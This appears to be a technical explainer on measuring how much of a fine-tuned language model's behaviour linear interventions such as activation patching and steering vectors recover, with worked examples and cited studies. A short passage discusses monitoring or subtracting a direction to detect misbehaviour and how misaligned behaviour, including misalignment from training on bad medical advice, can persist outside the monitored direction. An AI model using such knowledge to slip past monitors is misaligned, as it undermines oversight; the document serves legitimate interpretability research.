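# Behaviour that linear interventions leave unexplained in fine-tuned language models

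## Fine-tuning, activation patching and the meanings of "linear"

Fine-tuning is extra training that gives an existing language model, called the base model, a new skill, style or disposition. The base and fine-tuned models share an architecture and differ only in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers can therefore study what the training did by copying part of the fine-tuned model into the base model and measuring how much of the new behaviour appears. They usually copy only a few directions of the model's internal state or a few components of its weight change, because they can hope to understand something that small. Some of the behaviour usually fails to appear. For example, in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) studied models trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers. Copying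 the activity of a few toxicity-related neurons from these models reproduced only 2.5% to 24% of the drop in toxicity.

Write $m$ for whatever score measures the behaviour. Then

$$\text{recovered share}=\frac{m_{\text{patched}}-m_{\text{base}}}{m_{\text{ft}}-m_{\text{base}}},$$

and the unrecovered share is one minus this. It is tempting to put a missing 40% down to something nonlinear in the network. That is one possibility among at least six, and most of the others are duller and easier to check.

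### The network and its weight change

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. The running vector at each token position is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write layer $\ell$ as follows, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

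$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1}+\mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}),\qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell+\mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

Attention moves information between positions. Each attention head forms a query vector at the current position, compares it with the key vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and sums the value vectors from those positions, giving more weight to those whose keys match the query. The multi-layer perceptron (MLP) works on one position at a time. It multiplies the state by a matrix, passes each resulting number through a nonlinear function such as ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix. The numbers between the two matrices are the MLP's neurons. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the state into a score, or logit, for each possible next token.

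The state at any layer is thus the token's starting vector plus everything that earlier layers have added. This makes it natural to think of the network as a sum of parts, though what each part adds depends nonlinearly on what came before it.

The weight change of a matrix is $\Delta W = W_{\text{ft}}-W_{\text{base}}$. Full fine-tuning can alter every entry. LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced to make fine-tuning cheaper, freezes the original matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices whose product is the change:

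$$h = W_0x+BAx,\qquad B\in\mathbb{R}^{d\times r},\; A\in\mathbb{R}^{r\times k},\; r\ll \min(d,k).$$

For GPT-3, Hu and colleagues found that a rank $r$ of one or two could suffice where full rank is 12,288. For every input, the added term $BAx$ is a combination of the same $r$ directions. But the next layer's nonlinear functions transform this change differently for each text, so even with a rank-one update, the states of the original and fine-tuned models can differ in many directions a few layers further up.

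Singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a matrix into rank-one pieces, ordered by size. Each piece pairs an input direction with an output direction, and within each set the directions stand at right angles to one another. Take a two-by-two weight change:

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\3&5\end{pmatrix}=\sqrt{40}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\end{pmatrix}+\sqrt{10}\cdot\tfrac{1}{\sqrt5}\begin{pmatrix}2\\-1\end{pmatrix}\tfrac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\4&4\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}2&-2\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

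The singular values are $\sqrt{40}$ and $\sqrt{10}$. Their squares add up to 50, the sum of the squared entries, so by that measure the first piece accounts for 80% of the matrix. But for the input $(1,-1)$, the first piece gives zero and the smaller piece gives the whole output, $(4,-2)$. Researchers also apply SVD to a table of state differences, with one row $h_{\text{ft}}-h_{\text{base}}$ per input, to get candidate directions in the residual stream.

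### Copying states from one model into the other

Activation patching replaces internal activations in one run with activations from another. In the standard form, described in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), every run uses the same model. The researcher saves activations from a clean run, runs the model on a corrupted input, then repeats the corrupted run with one activation replaced by its saved value. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives the example of a model completing "The Colosseum is in" with one component's activation taken from "The Eiffel Tower is in". If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that component matters for recalling where landmarks are.

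To study fine-tuning, researchers keep the tokens fixed and change the model. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) does this with Llama-7B and Goat-7B, a version of Llama-7B fine-tuned on arithmetic. When asked which object is in which box, Llama-7B was right 66% of the time and Goat-7B 82%. Certain attention heads retrieve the answer, and copying their outputs from Goat-7B into Llama-7B raised Llama-7B's accuracy to Goat-7B's, so the copied outputs accounted for the whole gain in accuracy on this task.

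Whole-state patching copies everything at a site, where a site is a layer and token position or a set of them. Subspace patching copies only the part of the difference that lies along chosen directions:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h_{\text{base}}+PP^\top(h_{\text{ft}}-h_{\text{base}}).$$

The columns of $P$ are the directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others. Multiplying the difference between the two states by $P^\top$ gives the amount along each direction, and multiplying by $P$ turns those amounts back into a vector. Suppose $h_{\text{base}}=(1,0,2)$ and $h_{\text{ft}}=(4,4,2)$. Patching along $(1,0,0)$ gives $(4,0,2)$, which misses most of the difference, while patching along $(0.6,0.8,0)$ gives $(4,4,2)$, which captures all of it. With a single column $v$, the formula reduces to the one that Makelov and colleagues use, $h_{\text{base}}+(p_{\text{ft}}-p_{\text{base}})v$,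 where $p=v^\top h$. Distributed alignment search (DAS) patches in the same way, but trains $P$ so that the patch produces a chosen change in the output. Steering is cruder because it adds the same vector whatever the text.

Whole-state patching assumes nothing about how the network encodes information, so the behaviour it fails to recover cannot be attributed to a mistaken assumption about directions. That unrecovered share can still be large. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, copied the KV cache, the stored keys and values through which earlier tokens influence later ones, between base models and LoRA fine-tunes. After training on bad medical advice, Qwen2.5-7B gave misaligned answers 7.2% of the time, compared with 0.0% for the base model. The base model running on the fine-tuned model's full cache gave them 4.8% of the time, a recovered share of two thirds. Answering in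 German transferred well, but extracting records as JSON mostly did not. The fine-tuned model largely kept the JSON skill when it ran on the base model's cache for the prompt, so the skill depended mainly on the effect of the altered weights while the model was producing its answer.

The effect of activation patching depends as much on which token positions are patched as on what is copied into them. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports a score of −0.12 for the base OLMo 2 model and −0.50 for the fine-tuned one. Copying the fine-tuned model's states into the base model at the tokens of the text under discussion left the score between −0.17 and −0.05 at every layer tried, but copying the states after the text moved it to −0.50 at layer 12. In another model, the same kind of patch overshot, giving −0.48 where the fine-tuned model scored −0.04. A patched network combines states from two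 models and was never trained in that form, and some of its behaviour is found in neither model.

In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) copy selected weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model and leave the input unchanged. Their reason is that a component can look decisive under activation patching merely because it gathers signals from earlier components, whose weights may be the ones that training changed. Activation patching therefore shows where a change takes effect, but not necessarily which weights training changed.

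### Three claims that share a word

The best-known claim, the linear representation hypothesis, is that the network encodes information along directions. In the strong version, every feature (any property of the input that the network represents) has a direction, so a state is roughly a weighted sum $h\approx\sum_i\alpha_i\phi_i$ of directions $\phi_i$ with strengths $\alpha_i$. In the weak version, some features do. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, list counterexamples to the strong version, including days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. They also object, fairly, that the weak version is nearly unfalsifiable, because a defender can always reply that it doesn't cover the feature in question. They want each claim to specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and whether it concerns the formation of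 a representation (a linear classifier, or probe, can read the feature off the state) or its use (changing the representation changes the output accordingly).

The choice of feature can greatly affect a probe's accuracy. In one of their cases, a small network that predicts moves in the board game Othello, probes for black against white pieces reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "mine" against "yours" reached 99%.

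The circle is a counterexample to the idea that each feature has one direction, but it lies in a plane, and a $P$ with two columns copies the whole plane. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) relays the interpretability researcher Chris Olah's point that features with several dimensions are still mathematically linear.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that a transformer, though nonlinear, uses directions because of its architecture. Some connections inside it are plain matrices, such as the unembedding and the path by which an attention head copies values once its attention weights are fixed. If such a connection reads a feature from a state $h$ as $w^\top h$, differences between states at right angles to $w$ don't affect the reading. The information this connection uses must therefore lie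 along $w$, and along the same $w$ in every context. To test this, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 with an MLP in place of the unembedding. The MLP read off the answers with about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same states reached about 20%. In some training runs the network arranged its number vectors in the circular pattern known from earlier work, and in those runs the probe succeeded too.

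The argument holds, but it covers little. Its definition of a feature already requires that a linear map can decode it, so the theorem adds little to that premise. In an ordinary transformer, the MLP layers also read the residual stream, and they can extract information that no single linear readout would find. As Lee and colleagues point out, the other theoretical results cover only the final layer, whereas experiments tend to find the clearest linear structure in the middle layers. Linear encoding is therefore a reasonable but unproven first guess for a fine-tuned behaviour that forms in the middle layers.

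A separate claim is that the output responds additively to changes in the state. If $F(h)$ is the output and $a$ and $b$ are two changes, additivity means

$$F(h+a+b)-F(h)=[F(h+a)-F(h)]+[F(h+b)-F(h)].$$

This can fail even when the encoding is perfectly linear. For example, suppose a neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)$, where $s$ is the strength of some direction and starts at zero. Adding 0.75 to $s$ leaves the output at zero, but adding 0.75 twice raises it to 0.5. The effect can also level off as the intervention gets stronger. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this saturation among the practical departures from linearity, along with directions that drift from layer to layer.

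The remaining claim is that the output responds additively to changes in the weights. Sun and colleagues rely on it, as an approximation, to screen neurons too numerous to patch one by one: they multiply each weight's change by the sensitivity of the score to that weight and add up the products. This works for small enough changes. It can fail in a network with no nonlinear function anywhere, because two matrices in sequence multiply:

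$$(W_2+\Delta_2)(W_1+\Delta_1)=W_2W_1+W_2\Delta_1+\Delta_2W_1+\Delta_2\Delta_1.$$

Suppose both weights are single numbers equal to 1, and both changes are 0.5. Each change alone raises the output by 0.5, but together they raise it by 1.25. The extra 0.25 is an interaction, which is the effect of two changes made together minus the sum of their separate effects.

### Distributed changes can be linear

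A distributed change is one spread over many neurons, directions, layers or positions. It is not evidence against a linear account, though people sometimes treat it as such. If 10,000 neurons each shift by 0.01, the combined shift is a single vector of length 1, and patching along that direction copies all of it. Patching any ten of the neurons copies only a thousandth of the total. The DPO models come close to this example. Yang and colleagues found small shifts across all MLP neurons, with 52% to 58% of neurons lowering the state's projection onto a toxicity direction and the rest raising it, for a net reduction.

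### Where an unrecovered share can come from

- The measurement may be faulty, for instance because the two models' scores differ by little more than noise.
- The shift may vary with the input, so that a fixed vector fits it only on average.
- The patch may copy too few directions.
- It may act at too few sites, while other layers or positions carry the rest.
- Parts of the change may interact, each doing little without the others.
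- The network may encode some of the information nonlinearly, in a form that the chosen directions do not capture.

Several of these explanations can hold at once, and they call for different responses from anyone who relies on a linear account of what training changed. A developer might monitor one direction in a fine-tuned model to detect misbehaviour, or subtract that direction to try to remove it. If the missing 40% is measurement error, the monitor may already be as good as it can get. If it lies along three further directions, the developer should monitor those too. If it sits at token positions that aren't monitored, adding more directions at the old position will not help, and if it is encoded nonlinearly, it may need a different kind of detector. Barez and colleagues make the underlying point about refusal, the trained habit of declining harmful requests: a direction can steer a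 model towards or away from refusing without capturing everything about how the model represents refusal. The behaviour could therefore persist after the subtraction through whatever the patch left out.

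## Measuring how much of a behaviour an intervention recovers

Faulty measurement is the cheapest explanation of an unrecovered share to rule out, so an investigator should start there. The recovered share, $R$ for short, needs three average scores on the same prompts: one for the base model, one for the fine-tuned model and one for the base model with the patch. The mirror experiment copies base states into the fine-tuned model, whose score then becomes $m_{\text{ft}\leftarrow\text{base}}$, and measures how much of the behaviour disappears:

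$$R'=\frac{m_{\text{ft}}-m_{\text{ft}\leftarrow\text{base}}}{m_{\text{ft}}-m_{\text{base}}}$$

Suppose the base model scores −2 and the fine-tuned model scores +2. If the patch raises the base model's score to 0.4 and the reverse patch lowers the fine-tuned model's score to 1, $R$ is 60% and $R'$ is 25%.

### Sufficiency and reliance

$R$ measures how far the copied states are enough to produce the behaviour, and $R'$ measures how far the fine-tuned model relies on them. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, draw this distinction for patching within one model and illustrate it with logic gates. If the behaviour appears only when parts A and B are both present, copying A into the base model does nothing ($R=0$), but taking A out of the fine-tuned model removes the behaviour entirely ($R'=1$). If either part is enough alone, copying A gives $R=1$ and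 taking it out gives $R'=0$. When the parts' effects add up, $R$ and $R'$ are equal, so a gap between them is an early sign that the parts interact, at least on the scale used.

In real fine-tunes, activations can be sufficient to produce a behaviour without being necessary for it. Loos and Eberle trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer in German at a range of learning rates. At every rate, the base model answered in German 78–97% of the time when given the fine-tuned model's cache for all but the last token of the prompt. In the reverse patch, the fine-tuned model ran on the base model's cache. The model trained at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ stopped answering in German, but the one trained at $2\cdot10^{-4}$ still answered in German 86% of the time, so its own cache was largely unnecessary.

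Averaging the two directions hides differences in how parts contribute. A part that works only with another (0 and 1), a part with a full backup (1 and 0) and a part that contributes half (0.5 and 0.5) would all average 0.5. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an average over both directions and 500 combinations of templates. It is better to report the result for each direction separately.

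$R'$ can also understate a component's normal contribution, because other components sometimes compensate when it is disrupted. Heimersheim and Nanda cite earlier work in which this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect, so the disrupted component would appear to contribute only about 30% of its usual amount.

### Log odds and probability

When a behaviour is a choice between two answers, the usual score is the log odds, $\log p(a)-\log p(b)$, which equals the difference between the two logits. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts*, for instance, starts the model's answer with "I became slightly" and compares "safer" with "riskier" as the next word. Heimersheim and Nanda trust this score most when scores disagree. Apart from the small effect of normalisation, the logits are a linear function of the residual stream, so a component that always adds one unit to the log odds gets the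 same score whatever the other components do. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise an answer's probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on the starting probability.

This alone can create an unrecovered share. Suppose fine-tuning makes two changes, each of which adds 3 to log odds that start at −4.

| Changes present | Log odds | Probability | Recovered share, log odds | Recovered share, probability |
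|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | −4 | 0.018 | 0% | 0% |
| Either one | −1 | 0.269 | 50% | 29% |
| Both | 2 | 0.881 | 100% | 100% |

The two separate gains sum to exactly 100% in log odds but only 58% in probability, and the missing 42% comes from the scale alone. Probability is just as misleading when the changes are removed from the fine-tuned model. Removing either one lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.269, which is 71% of the total, so the two removals sum to 142%. The changes don't interact at all in log odds, but anyone looking only at probabilities would conclude that they work mainly in combination.

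*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* compares restoring several adjacent MLP layers at once with restoring each separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak joint effect was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the peak summed effect. These effects are measured in probability, and that choice of scale may explain some of the excess. It probably doesn't explain all of it, because the joint effect typically exceeded the sum by at least 20% across the metrics and settings tried.

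Log odds can also overstate recovery when a patch wrecks the model, because such a patch pushes the predictions towards uniform and the log odds towards zero. In the example above, a patch that destroyed all preference between the answers would move the score from −4 to 0, giving a recovered share of 67%. *Test, then Route* (2026) guards against this by also counting how often the preferred answer flips, and it accepts a flip only if the two answers together hold at least 0.30 of the probability.

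### Judged rates and KL divergence

Many fine-tuned behaviours, such as misalignment and sycophancy, are not a choice between two words, so researchers usually let the model write freely and count how often the behaviour appears. Loos and Eberle sampled 20 completions for each of 43 to 150 prompts and graded them with fixed rules or, for behaviours such as misalignment, with another language model. This rate is the measure closest to what people care about, but, like a probability, it changes by different amounts at different points on its scale for the same underlying change in the model.

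The choice of scale matters for the misalignment result, where the patch recovered two thirds of the behaviour (4.8% against 7.2%). Log odds are undefined for the base model's observed rate of 0.0%. If its true rate were 0.1%, the log odds for the base model, the patched model and the fine-tuned model would be about −6.9, −3.0 and −2.6, and the recovered share would be 90%. Both shares are valid. The two-thirds figure describes how many bad answers the patch brings back. The 90% figure is a better starting point for asking whether parts add up, but it depends heavily on a base rate that the sample is too small to estimate precisely.

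Judged rates also need a check for broken output. Loos and Eberle's judge excluded incoherent answers from the misalignment rate, so a patch that ruined many answers could distort the rate among the rest. They graded coherence separately for some tasks and found it nearly unchanged, with average scores of 97 to 99 out of 100. The exception was a task that turned requests into structured commands. When the fine-tuned model ran on base-model cache entries throughout, 17–41% of its completions got stuck in repetition loops, so some of the apparent loss of skill on that task was general breakdown.

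KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, covers every possible next token. One natural version of the recovered share is

$$R_{\mathrm{KL}}=1-\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,p_{\text{patched}})}{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,p_{\text{base}})}.$$

Any departure from the fine-tuned model's predictions worsens the patch's score, so damaging the model doesn't improve it. However, differences in punctuation or phrasing also affect the score, even when they have nothing to do with the behaviour.

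For part of their work, Loos and Eberle instead divide the patched model's divergence from the base model by the sum of its divergences from the base and fine-tuned models. This normalisation no longer protects against giving credit to a patched model that resembles neither. Divergences of 20 from base and 10 from fine-tuned give a score of 0.67, the same as divergences of 2 and 1. Loos and Eberle acknowledge that shifts away from both models affect the score.

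Recent studies often compute several scores from the same runs, which takes little extra work. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) applies the same recovery formula to log odds, stated confidence and the rate at which the first token changes. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) reports both the logit difference and the log-probability of each answer. Different scores can agree, as in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025), where KL divergence and a measure of circuit error were highly correlated in every experiment (a circuit is a set of components that researchers propose as responsible for a task). When scores disagree, log odds are better for testing whether parts add up, but the judged rate better shows if the missing part matters in practice.

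### Fixed text and free generation

Researchers can score a model on text they supply or on text it writes itself. With supplied text, known as teacher forcing, every run sees the same tokens, so comparisons between patches are precise. Scoring only the start of an answer can miss errors later in it. The accuracy score in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), a study of how models compare numbers, checked only the leading digit, so it also counted answers that mixed digits from two different numbers. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) adds up the log-probabilities of every token in an answer, to avoid judging a long number by its first piece.

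But the supplied text can itself induce the behaviour. After twenty words of German, a base model will probably continue in German without any patch, so the two models barely differ on the late tokens of a German answer. In free generation, a small shift at the first token can determine the language of the whole answer. A sensible plan is to compare many patches on fixed text, then confirm the important ones by sampling.

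### Small denominators

The recovered share is the gain from an intervention divided by the difference between the two models, so it becomes erratic when the models score nearly the same. Suppose fine-tuning raises the log odds by 4, 4 and 0.1 on three prompts, and a patch raises them by 2, 2 and 1. The shares for the individual prompts are 50%, 50% and 1,000%, which average 367%. Dividing the average gain by the average difference instead gives 62%.

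In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) re-examined a circuit in GPT-2 that completes sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for". Averaging each prompt's percentage gave a substantially higher score than dividing the averages, and a few prompts had scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

Some current work still averages the individual ratios, including *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*. The practice is less risky there because the differences average 10 to 13 logits. The ratio of averages is the safer default, but it still requires a real difference between the models. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* uses a threshold of $10^{-6}$ to check that no denominator is almost exactly zero. Passing such a check doesn't establish that there is a real difference.

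Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) use a better rule in *Whose Effect Is It?*, where they patch states between two inputs to one model. They keep a case only if the 95% interval for the total effect lies above zero. The equivalent for fine-tuning is to show first that $m_{\text{ft}}-m_{\text{base}}$ is clearly positive on the chosen prompts. Filtering on the success of the intervention itself is more problematic. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) leaves a task out of the patching analysis if a steering vector achieves accuracy of 10% or less. That is reasonable for locating where working vectors act, but in a study of unrecovered behaviour it would exclude the cases of most interest.

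### Bootstrapping and control patches

A bootstrap estimates how much the share would vary with a different sample of prompts. The investigator draws the same number of prompts at random with replacement, recomputes the three averages and their ratio, and repeats this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the ratios is the interval. Each draw should keep a prompt's three scores together, because a prompt that is unusual for one model tends to be unusual for the other.

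The prompt is the right unit to resample, even when each prompt has many completions. 100 prompts with 20 completions each give 2,000 answers, but if the answers to each prompt always agree, only 100 observations are independent. Treating all 2,000 as independent would then make the interval about 4.5 times too narrow. Loos and Eberle resample whole prompts for this reason.

*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates the noise in its scores by comparing pairs of bootstrap samples from the same 200 prompts and taking the 95th percentile of the difference. The median across tasks was 5.6 percentage points, so on a typical task a gap between 60% and 64% would have been within the noise. In one case, where the score with the circuit empty was almost the same as the full model's, the figure was about 122 points. A bootstrap over prompts measures only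 the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. A second fine-tuning run with a different random seed might give a very different share.

Two control patches catch other mistakes. An identity patch copies a model's own states back into it, which should change nothing, so any change points to a bug, such as an off-by-one error in the layer or token position. A random patch shows how much an arbitrary intervention of the same size would achieve. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) compared each of 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of equal size, and each circuit outperformed all 100.

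Matching the size of a random control takes more care when the intervention patches directions. Sixteen random directions in a state of 4,096 numbers capture on average only 0.4% of the squared length of the difference between two states, so almost any chosen set would outperform them. Rescaling the random patch to the same length as the real one makes the comparison fairer.

### Scores that depend on the method

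An intervention's score can depend on the metric used. In one experiment in *Towards Best Practices* on how GPT-2 XL recalls facts, the total effect at the last subject token was 4.33 times that at the middle subject tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Recall therefore appears concentrated in one place under the first metric and spread out under the second. Measuring by probability also missed one of two attention heads that work against the correct answer, because the answer's probability was already down to 0.03 before the patch and the head could hardly lower it further.

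Miller and colleagues varied the ablation method, which is how an experiment disables everything outside the circuit. The original evaluation of the GPT-2 circuit reported that it recovered 87% of the logit difference. This score rose substantially when they disabled connections between components instead of whole components, and fell when they disabled components at every token position. Some reasonable combinations of these choices gave median scores well above 100%. They also studied tiny transformers compiled from known programs, in which one connection carries only information about token positions. Replacing the connection's values with zeros destroys that information, but replacing them with values from another prompt preserves it, so whether the connection counts as part of the circuit depends on the replacement values.

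Comparing a base model with its fine-tuned version avoids part of this problem, because each model's states on the same tokens can serve as replacement values for the other's. Researchers still have to choose the positions, components, direction and score.

Later work suggests that poor scores on individual prompts don't always mean something important is missing. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) selected a separate circuit for each prompt, and the scores still varied widely. In one example, the error was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to around 80 as the circuit grew. Adding correct parts can therefore make a partial reconstruction worse before it gets better, probably because helpful and opposing parts no longer balance.

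### A sequence of nested interventions

Once the measurement is sound, the investigator can locate the missing behaviour with a series of patches, each including the one before. In an invented example, fine-tuning raises the log odds of a behaviour from −2 to +2, and a site is one token position at a middle layer.

| Intervention on the base model | Log odds | Recovered share | Gain from this step |
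|---|---|---|---|
| None | −2.0 | 0% | |
| Constant vector at one site | −0.4 | 40% | 40 points |
| 16 directions at that site | 0.4 | 60% | 20 points |
| Whole state at that site | 0.8 | 70% | 10 points |
| Whole state at every position of that layer | 1.4 | 85% | 15 points |
| The same, plus fine-tuned weights in everything after that layer | 2.0 | 100% | 15 points |

The constant vector is the average difference between the two models' states. Adding it recovers the part of the behaviour that needs only the same shift on every input. The 16 directions should include the direction of this vector, or the steps are not nested. The 16-direction patch copies a different amount along each direction for each input, so the extra 20 points suggest that the shift varies with the text. Copying a varying amount along only the constant vector's direction would show whether the shift varies in strength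 or in direction.

Patching the whole state at the site recovers another 10 points. The 16 directions may have been too few, or some of the information may be encoded nonlinearly in the part of the state they leave out. The whole-state patch would recover it in either case, so this step doesn't distinguish between the two explanations. The next 15 points come from other token positions, so adding more directions at the original site would not have recovered them directly.

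The last step can be interpreted with more certainty. Its 15 points must come from weights that fine-tuning changed after the patched layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, within one model, copying the states at every position of a layer from one input's run to another's reproduces the full change in output exactly, provided the inputs line up token by token. This holds because everything after that layer depends on the input only through those states. When the states come from a different model, the outputs can differ only if the weights after that layer differ. For generated text, the patch must also cover each new token. A patch at only some positions is not guaranteed to recover the full change, and the share it recovers can exceed 100%.

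However, the gain from each part can depend on which parts have already been added. Suppose a state patch alone adds 1 to the log odds, the later weights alone add 1, and both together add 4. Whichever is added first gets credit for 25% of the change, and the other gets 75%. In the table, the later weights add 15 points on top of the fine-tuned states, but on ordinary base-model states they might add nothing, or twice as much. Running the sequence in reverse, by putting base states and weights into the fine-tuned model, shows whether the order matters. If it does, the investigator should report a range instead of a single breakdown.

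The share recovered also depends on the layer. Copying the last layer's output at the final position from the fine-tuned model into the base model recovers everything about the next token except the effects of changes to the final normalisation and the unembedding. If training left those two unchanged, the share is exactly 100% for any behaviour, because the copied output already determines the fine-tuned model's answer. Heimersheim and Nanda make the general point that a copied component was computed from the correct version of every earlier layer, so copying it can restore a behaviour without showing which earlier parts produced it. They judge a recovered share against the size of the patch, and consider 80% of the behaviour from 1% of the components more impressive than 90% from 10%. Because later layers include the effects of earlier ones, an investigator who picks the layer with the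 highest share will drift towards the end of the network, where the share is least informative about how the behaviour arises.

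## Testing whether one constant vector is enough

The simplest account of a fine-tune is that training made the model add the same vector to its residual stream whatever the text. To test it, an investigator runs both models on the same prompts and averages the difference between their states at one site:

$$\bar d=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N d_i,\qquad d_i=h_{\text{ft}}(x_i)-h_{\text{base}}(x_i).$$

The investigator then adds $\bar d$ to the base model's state at that site and measures the recovered share on prompts left out of the average, because a vector averaged over coding questions may work only on coding questions.

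An investigator can also train a vector by freezing the base model's weights and adjusting the added vector by gradient descent until the model gives the desired answers. Studies often report trained vectors alongside averaged differences, but the two are evidence for different things. An averaged difference is a measurement of the fine-tuned model. A vector can be trained without the fine-tuned model, so its success shows only that adding one vector can produce the behaviour in the base model, and fine-tuning may have produced it differently.

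### A fixed direction with a varying size

The next simplest account comes from rank-one LoRA, which adds $ba^\top$ to a matrix. For an input $x$, this shifts the output by $(a^\top x)\,b$. The shift is always along $b$, but its coefficient depends on the input and can change sign. Suppose $a^\top x$ is 1, 2 and 3 on three prompts. The average shift is $2b$, which is right for the second prompt and off by $b$ for the others. If the values are instead −2, 0 and 2, the average is zero and the constant vector does nothing, although the fine-tune uses only one direction.

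A constant vector accounts for this much of the squared shift in the states:

$$\frac{\|\bar d\|^2}{\frac1N\sum_i\|d_i\|^2}$$

A constant vector equal to the mean shift accounts for 86% of the shifts' total squared size when they measure 1, 2 and 3 along one direction, and for 0% when they measure −2, 0 and 2. The share of the behaviour that the vector recovers may be higher or lower than its share of the shift in the states, so it still has to be measured separately.

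If subspace patching along $\bar d$ alone does much better than adding the constant vector, the variation in size along that direction matters. This doesn't establish that the fine-tune is equivalent to a rank-one weight change, because the patch takes its amounts from a run of the fine-tuned model, which may have computed them in a way that a rank-one change can't reproduce. If the average $\bar d$ is close to zero, the investigator needs another way to find the direction, such as SVD of the differences.

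### Vectors extracted from fine-tuned models

*Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for the constant-vector account. In out-of-context reasoning, a model answers questions unlike its training data by using something it could only have inferred from that data. For example, a model trained to pick the risky option in invented scenarios, with nothing labelled as risky, may later describe itself as risk-seeking. In other tasks, the model had to identify a codenamed city from its distances to other cities, or describe a function from examples of its inputs and outputs.

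Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B with rank-64 LoRA, often applied to a single matrix in a single layer. They recorded the vector the adapter added at each of the last 20 tokens of a training example and the last 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. The cosine similarities between these 40 vectors almost always had an absolute value close to one, so the vectors lay along essentially one direction, although the adapter's rank allowed up to 64.

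But taking the absolute value hides the sign, so the shifts $b$ and $-b$ score a perfect one even though their average is zero. The histogram supports a fixed direction but doesn't test whether the size is constant. Wang and colleagues tested the size separately, by condensing the adapter's additions into one vector of average size and adding it regardless of the input. On a task where the codename stood for the function $3x+2$, these extracted vectors matched the adapter in early layers, but their results varied more and generalised less well.

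The choice of which fine-tune to explain also favours the constant-vector account. On the function and city tasks, adapters on all layers barely learned to reason out of context, perhaps because they overfitted, while a single-layer adapter did learn it to some degree. For those tasks, the constant vector explains a fine-tune restricted to one matrix.

Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, extended the comparison to three behaviours: making risky choices, writing insecure code, and playing a game in which the model tries to get someone to say a secret word. The scores are the proportion of answers in which the model correctly describes what it was trained to do. The extracted vector is the single direction that best fits the adapter's effect on the last 20 tokens (the first principal component).

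| Intervention | Risky choices | Insecure code | Secret word "ring" | Secret word "spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 32, all layers | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| LoRA, rank 1, one matrix | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.56 |
| Extracted vector | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| Trained vector | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.66 | 0.61 |

Scores in the first column are at the ceiling, so they can't be used to compare the methods. In the other columns, the extracted vector comes close to the rank-one adapter. That adapter can write along only one direction, so the near match mainly shows that variation in the size of what it writes mattered little. The vector falls further short of the larger adapter, at least for "spring" (0.53 against 0.68).

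Converting these scores into the share of the effect recovered requires a base rate. For insecure code, vectors taken from the risky-choice task scored 0.18 to 0.22, a rough estimate of what an irrelevant vector would score. With a base rate of 0.2, the extracted vector would recover 86% of the rank-one adapter's effect.

### Vectors that recover too much

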